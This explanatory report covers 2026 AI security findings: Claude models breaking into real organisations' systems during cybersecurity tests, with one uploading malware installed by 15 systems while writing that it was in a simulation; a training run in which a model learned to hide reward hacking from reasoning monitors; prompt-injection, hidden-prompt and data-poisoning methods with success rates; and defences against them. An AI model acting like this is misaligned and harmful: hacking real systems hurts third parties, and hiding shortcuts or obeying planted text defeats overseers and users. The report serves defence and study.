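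A developer that has kept its records can also search them after learning what to look for. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given some of them access.

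Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and, within a day, found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The incidents involved only six of the runs. Reviewers picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic did better because it knew to look for signs of internet access.

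Even so, the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search provides much stronger evidence than the first, although Claude would not have seen any incident that the software failed to flag.

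Anthropic could do this because the tests were its own and it had kept the records. If a customer's agent did something similar under zero data retention, the developer might have nothing to search.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI monitors the full record of GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. In principle, a monitor could spot a bad plan before the model carries it out, or find in an agent's reasoning that its tests failed. But the written reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

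In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training.

Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from various points in the record. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude wrote.

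Anthropic tried new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three original incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the same reasoning misled the monitor into treating the incident as if nothing real was at stake. The misuse classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but Anthropic had switched such safeguards off for the tests to measure what the models could do.

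Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. A model rewarded for good results may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If the reward system penalises any mention of a shortcut in the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

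Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this seems to have happened. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could therefore have caught at most 89% of the hacks at first and 64% later. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement.

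In a comparable run where the reward system had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though the run was small and not part of any production model.

Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training may not be enough if the model can control what it writes in that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

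## Attacks made through prompts and outside content

An agent that deletes a customer's files may have made a mistake, or it may have followed an instruction that someone planted in a web page it read. The customer's request and the planted instruction both reach the model as text. Developers have made models much better at ignoring planted instructions, but no developer can guarantee that a model will ignore all of them.

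### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers know how to fix. A shop's website might look up an order by inserting whatever the visitor types in the order number box into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a number, the database may carry it out and return other customers' records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database treats the input only as something to look up.

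NIST (2025) likens prompt injection to SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems because in both, data and instructions share one channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database handles commands and stored values differently, but a language model treats everything it receives as one sequence of tokens, including any markers that label an e-mail as data. The markers therefore make the model less likely to obey instructions in the e-mail, but it still can.

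David C, a technical director at the centre, prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

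A rule to ignore all instructions in outside content would not work, because users often want a model to follow such instructions. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its website, or to carry out the requests in her manager's last e-mail. The agent has to work out which instructions serve her purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to serve it.

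### Attacks by users and attacks on users

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. A direct attack comes from the user, who controls the prompt, while an indirect attack comes from a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an e-mail. The table gives examples for each of the four attacker goals in the taxonomy.

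| Attacker's goal | Direct attack by a user | Indirect attack by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the service | Tying up the model with needless work | Getting an assistant to stop using its search tool |
| Corrupt its behaviour | Getting a shop's agent to misuse its tools | Getting an assistant to recommend a fraudulent product |
| Obtain private information | Extracting documents that the deployer gave the model | Getting an assistant to forward the user's e-mails |
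| Enable misuse | Getting forbidden help, usually with a jailbreak | Not usually the aim |

A third party who plants text in a web page to attack AI assistants may not have an account that the developer or deployer can ban, and may never learn which assistants have read the text. But they can open an account on the product they are targeting and test attacks until one works.

Attackers are already trying indirect attacks outside the laboratory. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, another security company, Barracuda, reported phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

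Many assistants also save facts about a user between conversations, such as a preferred writing style. If an attacker gets an instruction into this memory, it can affect answers weeks later. A developer reviewing one of those later conversations would see an ordinary question and a plausible answer, with no sign of the attack.

### Planted instructions that bias answers

Businesses have tried to use assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites with buttons that offered a summary of the page from the visitor's AI assistant, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software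 for making such buttons was marketed as a way to get more attention from AI assistants.

Someone who clicked one of these buttons on a financial blog might later ask an assistant where to invest her savings and get an answer that favours that blog. She would have little reason to suspect it, although many assistants let users inspect and delete the information the assistant has saved. Microsoft counted only attempts, so its count shows that companies want to do this but not how many people have received biased advice. It also said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

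Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers get help from a chatbot, with or without permission. Some scientists have tried to exploit this by putting instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in text that human readers would not see. In July 2025, Lin identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Most only demanded praise or acceptance, but three specified which strengths the review should stress and which trivial faults it should mention.

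Eighteen is probably an undercount, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit for review and remove them before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites, so the practice may have been mostly limited to computer science.

Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would not need to help the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose a careless reviewer just as well.

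In one experiment that Lin cites, hidden instructions raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions led several AI review systems to give higher scores and report fewer weaknesses. But when Lin asked a chatbot specifically for criticism, the hidden text made no difference. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for an overall verdict is therefore probably easier to mislead than one who asks it what is wrong with the paper.

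### Making the model harder to fool

Developers use adversarial training against prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company built to attack its other models. GPT-Red plants text in a simulated e-mail, web page or file, observes how the target model responds, and tries again. During training, GPT-Red was rewarded when a target followed the planted instruction, and the target was rewarded when it resisted and still completed the user's task. Requiring the target to complete the task prevented it from earning the reward by ignoring everything it read.

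GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the new model became more resistant without losing any normal capabilities. But the training reduced known weaknesses without always eliminating them. One family of attacks had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and OpenAI says only that its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

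Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come before the deployer's system prompt, which comes before the user's request, and outside content should have no authority of its own. This works well when a user openly tries to override the system prompt. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts in OpenAI's tests. It works less well when an instruction is attributed to the wrong source. The buttons that Microsoft found put a company's instruction into the user's own message, so a model that ranks sources correctly would give that instruction the user's authority.

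A deployer that cannot retrain the model can change the prompt instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two simple ways to do this. One marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside content. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set succeeded against these defences. When an automated attacker adjusted its attempts to each defence, more than 95% succeeded against both. Human attackers also got past both, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. Testing a defence only against old attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

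Screening uses a classifier to look for planted instructions before the main model reads the content. Where attacks are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms, as with the classifiers that look for misuse. For example, a security newsletter that quotes an attack to explain it may trigger the classifier. David C warns against blocking a list of known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. NIST adds that a screening model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

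It is easier to check a document for hidden text than to check what its text means. Lin suggests that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text that software reads from an image of the page. Any difference may reveal text that human readers cannot see, however it is worded. An attacker can avoid this check by leaving the instruction visible in a document that nobody is likely to read closely.

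### What the 2026 tests found

Repetition helps these attackers just as it helps a user who keeps resending a refused request. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker might get those 100 tries by sending the same e-mail to 100 employees who use the same assistant.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation predicts, while one who keeps trying against a well-defended task may do worse. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, a level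 that independent attempts would have reached by the eighth. The difference is probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others very hard.

The table gives attack success rates from tests of indirect injection published between February and September 2026. VentureBeat reported the Opus figures, Digital Applied (2026) reported the Fable figure, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported the first GPT-5.6 Sol figure. The other figures come from OpenAI.

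| Model and task | Attacker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 tries | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing | Rate per try | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive, 200 tries per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, various agent tasks | GPT-Red, which can adapt; rate per try | 3.77% |
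| GPT-6 Astra, various agent tasks | GPT-Red, which can adapt; rate per try | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, various agent tasks | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks, 15 tries | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, various agent tasks | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks, 15 tries | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the task. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a screen, attacks succeeded most of the time given enough tries. A company that plans to use an agent for browsing therefore learns little from a coding score.

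Safeguards outside the model's training cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5% per try, VentureBeat reported. When the model's extended reasoning was also turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

OpenAI's figures show that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. The success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell by a factor of 18. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train both models, so this test partly measures how well they learned to resist the kind of attack used in their training. The success rate of the 1,810 fixed attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, fell by a factor of about three. This result is probably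 a better guide to how Astra copes with other people's attacks, but it may still overstate Astra's resistance because the attacks were collected earlier in the year and could not adapt to its defences.

The companies tested different tasks and counted successes differently, so these figures don't support a ranking. For example, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark when Anthropic released it in June, but that result is little help in predicting how it would fare against GPT-Red. The figures also don't give the chance that a particular business will suffer a breach, which depends in part on how often attackers target it and what its agents have permission to do.

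### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Fifty cents was the lowest price the system allowed. If ordinary software had prevented the agent from selling anything below cost, GPT-Red could not have obtained those bargains, however thoroughly it fooled the model. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement. He also endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should be able to do only what that person could do. A customer isn't allowed to cancel other people's orders, so an agent reading that customer's message shouldn't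 be able to either.

This rule makes the agent less useful. After reading an e-mail from a stranger, an assistant could not add the stranger's proposed meeting to the user's calendar. The deployer must either drop such features or ask the user to approve each action.

OpenAI gives its agents a policy for when to ask the user for approval, such as before certain purchases. It tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests covered some of the harmful actions that prompt injection can cause, but they did not measure injection specifically.

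| Unwanted action | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0%, 7.4% | 6.8%, 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1%, 8.8% | 4.3%, 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9%, 8.4% | 1.7%, 1.4% |

The policy helped the weaker model a lot and the stronger one only a little, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. It also relies on the model to recognise when it should ask for approval, which an attacker may be able to prevent. Software that blocks every payment until the user clicks a button is more reliable, but users who have approved many harmless payments may stop reading the requests carefully.

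Developers also try to find and fix weaknesses after release. Anthropic has run a live bug bounty across several kinds of agent, rewarding outsiders who report successful attacks. NIST cautions that tests of this sort can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. Once developers know about an attack, they can often adjust a filter or a system prompt quickly, while retraining the model takes longer. Either fix may still fail to stop a variation of the same attack.

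Monitoring may reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine suggests that attackers can avoid detection by practising on a copy, so that they make most of their mistakes where the target company cannot see them.

### Managing the problem or designing it away

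David C concludes that companies can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. David C notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and caused a decade of data breaches before safer defaults spread. He fears similar breaches from AI products whose designers don't plan for prompt injection.

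The more optimistic view is that a system can be secure even if the model inside it remains easy to fool. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major papers on such designs. NIST describes two options: using several models with different permissions, and letting models handle untrusted material only through a narrow interface.

Suppose an assistant arranges meetings from a user's e-mails. One model could read each e-mail, with no access to her files and no ability to send anything. It would output only a date and time, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. A second model, which never sees the e-mails, could then use her calendar. An attacker could still cause a meeting to appear on the wrong day, but he could not get the assistant to send him a confidential file, because a date and time cannot contain that instruction.

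This removes a whole class of attack, while adversarial training can only make it less likely. It works only if the deployer sets the permissions correctly, and it suits narrow, predictable tasks better than open requests such as "deal with my inbox". For payments, medical records and other uses where one failure would be serious, the loss of flexibility is probably worth accepting. For low-stakes browsing, a well-trained model with good filters may be enough.

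Restricted design does much less to prevent biased answers. An AI reviewer has to read the paper it is judging, and the attacker wants to influence the judgement itself, so there is no forbidden action to block. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave part of this problem unsolved. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got papers more favourable AI reviews just by rewording their abstracts, with no hidden instructions.

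## Attacks made through training data and published sources

An attacker can also publish false or slanted material for a model to learn from or look up, which can distort its answers even if the material contains no instructions. Suppose a company fills hundreds of web pages with the claim that its herbal pills cure migraine. A developer may collect those pages for a training dataset, and a model trained on it may repeat the claim a year later without citing a source. A chatbot that searches the web may find one of the pages within days and summarise it for a user who asks about migraine.

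An operator can block a page that its chatbot retrieves, but this won't remove a claim the model learned in training, because the claim has already affected the weights. Users often can't tell whether the chatbot retrieved a claim or learned it in training, though asking again with web search turned off can give a clue.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. GAO has linked this risk to data scraped from public sources. Targeted poisoning changes what a model tells everyone about a chosen subject, such as a vaccine or a car maker. Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests may not detect it.

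### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% of the data would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.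 Larger models train on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in further training of finished models. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This backdoor is more worrying than one that produces gibberish, but the attacker would need to add examples to a much smaller dataset, which developers usually keep private.

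Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish is simple and harmless, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to hide flaws in software or lie about a vaccine. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. They did not put the models they had trained from scratch through realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its stage of training as well as its size, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

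### What survives filtering and post-training

Two studies from 2026 fill some of these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a training dataset. They simulated this on saved copies of pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these gives

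0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one page in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated software makes this feasible, though they used one public set of filters, and the leading developers may use stricter ones. Planted advertisements failed completely, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

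Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

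Backdoors behaved differently in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study by Anthropic researchers and others (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

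| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers | Unusual trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored about as well as clean models on standard tests, so a developer who checked only their general ability would have had no warning.

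It isn't clear why larger models lost more of the bias but kept more of the backdoor. Post-training may correct a bias that affects many ordinary answers but leave a backdoor in place because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. The attacks and models also differed in other ways, and the amounts of poison were far apart. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to one token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. That amount is close to Souly and colleagues', but an attack that sometimes works is much weaker evidence than one that works reliably.

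### Medical falsehoods and state media

Targeted poisoning can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) describes models trained on data in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the tokens. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

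The increase is modest, and adversarial prompts are not typical of what patients ask. But medicine should be fairly hard to poison because so much reliable text exists about it. In the study's dataset, most mentions of medical concepts came from a public archive of research papers and abstracts. Names of specific medicines were among the rarest terms, so there would probably be less accurate text to counter a lie about an obscure drug than a lie about strokes.

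A government can slant a model's answers without attacking the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public Chinese-language training dataset with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the documents in the dataset shared long passages with those articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

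The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries with their own languages, models portrayed governments more favourably where the state had more control over the media. Other differences between languages might explain part of that correlation, but the training experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work.

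Waight and colleagues ran their original audits on older models. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed phrases from Chinese state media from memory at substantially higher rates.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. NewsGuard argues that the network is trying to reach chatbots instead of human readers.

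NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers and debunked them in 48%, while 18% of the answers were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure, 5%, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure details from Pravda stories. They put each prompt to four chatbots in two cities, four times in each, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links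 to support the claim.

Nearly all of the citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the ones about obscure details. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the citations resulted from data voids, topics with few reliable sources. They argued that if the network had manipulated the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using prompts designed to get around safeguards, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. According to *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece in Al Jazeera, two-thirds of the prompts were written to provoke falsehoods. Such prompts are a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but they can't show how often an ordinary user will see propaganda.

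The Harvard study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, all submitted on one day, so another 13 prompts might have given a very different figure. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, so the presence of a void does not rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist who invents an event, for example, creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered. Neither study established whether Pravda articles had changed any model's weights or had only turned up in its web searches.

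NewsGuard's later tests covered false claims in the news more generally. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated these claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, as chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims in January 2026, but this test used only ten claims.

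### The latest figures

Three studies from the second half of 2026 give very different rates, mainly because their questions differed. Euronews (2026) reported on a study by the British think tank Demos that tested claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) gave its results. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids for its study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) described an automated test that drew its questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

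| Testers | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 50 claims from the sanctioned outlet | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported or amplified the claim; 52% rebutted it |
| GDI | Contested or false Russian claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even on propaganda topics |

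Greene and Shapiro's test is the best guide to what most people asking about Ukraine will see. It is by far the largest, and the rate fell further on questions that did not come from propaganda. Which model did best depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

GDI's 70% is compatible with that result because it applies only to topics with few reliable sources. It also includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48% and about 34%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, it sometimes answered that Russia had and sometimes that there was no evidence.

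The 2026 results fit the data-void explanation better than the idea that propaganda has contaminated chatbots' answers in general. But reliable coverage doesn't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated misinformation both before and after it published articles on the claims. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

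### Keeping false material out of training data

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Checking a random sample doesn't help much either. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

Automated filters can scan all the training data, and wrongly flagging harmless material does less harm here than in misuse detection, where users can lose their accounts. Discarding a million harmless documents out of a billion removes only 0.1% of the dataset. Letting poisoned data through is the more serious error, and an attacker can offset a filter that removes 90% of it by planting ten times as much. Filters that judge writing quality are also poor at detecting well-written lies. In Graf and colleagues'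 simulation, 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of real ones got past the filters.

Developers can instead leave out known propaganda sites. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site, so a list of such sites would miss most of the copies. Filtering by source is also harder when reliable publishers block crawlers or charge for access while state media are free. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found this imbalance in its study of chatbots' citations. Graf and colleagues suggest removing readers' comments before training, or being more suspicious of text that has appeared since the last crawl.

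Some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of stored text, and an attacker who buys an expired address can put new material there. The dataset's creator can guard against this by publishing a content hash for each page, a short code calculated from the page's contents. A developer who later downloads the page can recalculate the code and discard the page if the two codes differ. This check misses pages that were already false when the creator recorded them, and it also excludes pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling.

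Removing duplicates works best against campaigns that publish the same text many times, as the Pravda network does. But it leaves one copy of each text, and an attacker can use AI to write hundreds of different versions. In Graf and colleagues' tests, removing duplicate documents did not affect whether planted comments survived. Having a model rewrite the training text removed some cruder kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

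### Testing and repairing a trained model

A developer can also look for backdoors after training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use a model's internals and a small set of clean data to detect a poisoned model or a suspicious input. Customers with only API access can't use these methods, just as they can't use probes.

Finding a backdoor by trying every possible trigger is usually impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about 32 years. Testers can do better if they guess what an attacker would want, such as an agent that misbehaves only on one company's computers. The naturally occurring trigger in Hu and colleagues' study worked with variations that weren't in the training data, so a tester would not have needed to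 guess its exact wording.

Removing poisoned documents from a dataset does not repair a model already trained on them. Training blends the influence of each document with that of millions of others across the weights, and developers have no easy way to remove it without making the model worse. They can return to a copy saved earlier in training only if they know when the poisoned documents first entered training. Further training on clean text may weaken the effect, but developers cannot easily confirm that a backdoor is gone if they do not know its trigger. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from the beginning, which is very expensive and works only if the developer has found the poisoned documents.

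### Checking sources and answers

Retrieval is easier to fix because the operator can change which pages a chatbot uses without changing the model. FDD recommends ranking state media lower. GDI tested a stronger measure on Claude, a list of 191 excluded sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers involved the listed sites, and with it only one did. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often, 10 times in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar problem in 2025. After it stopped quoting Pravda sites, it began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, The Decoder reported.

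Another option is to check the answer before the user sees it. The Nature Medicine study compared models' medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, though the second figure would be lower where harmful answers were rarer. This approach suits settled medical knowledge better than news, because a database has no entry to check a newly invented event against. A checker that searches the web may find the same planted pages as the chatbot.

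In a data void, a chatbot may do best to tell the user how weak the evidence is. When GDI asked about the Ukrainian village, Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that every report it found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could help by warning chatbots when a query has few reliable results. More warnings and refusals would make chatbots less convenient for people asking about real events that few outlets have covered.

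## What the US Government Accountability Office found

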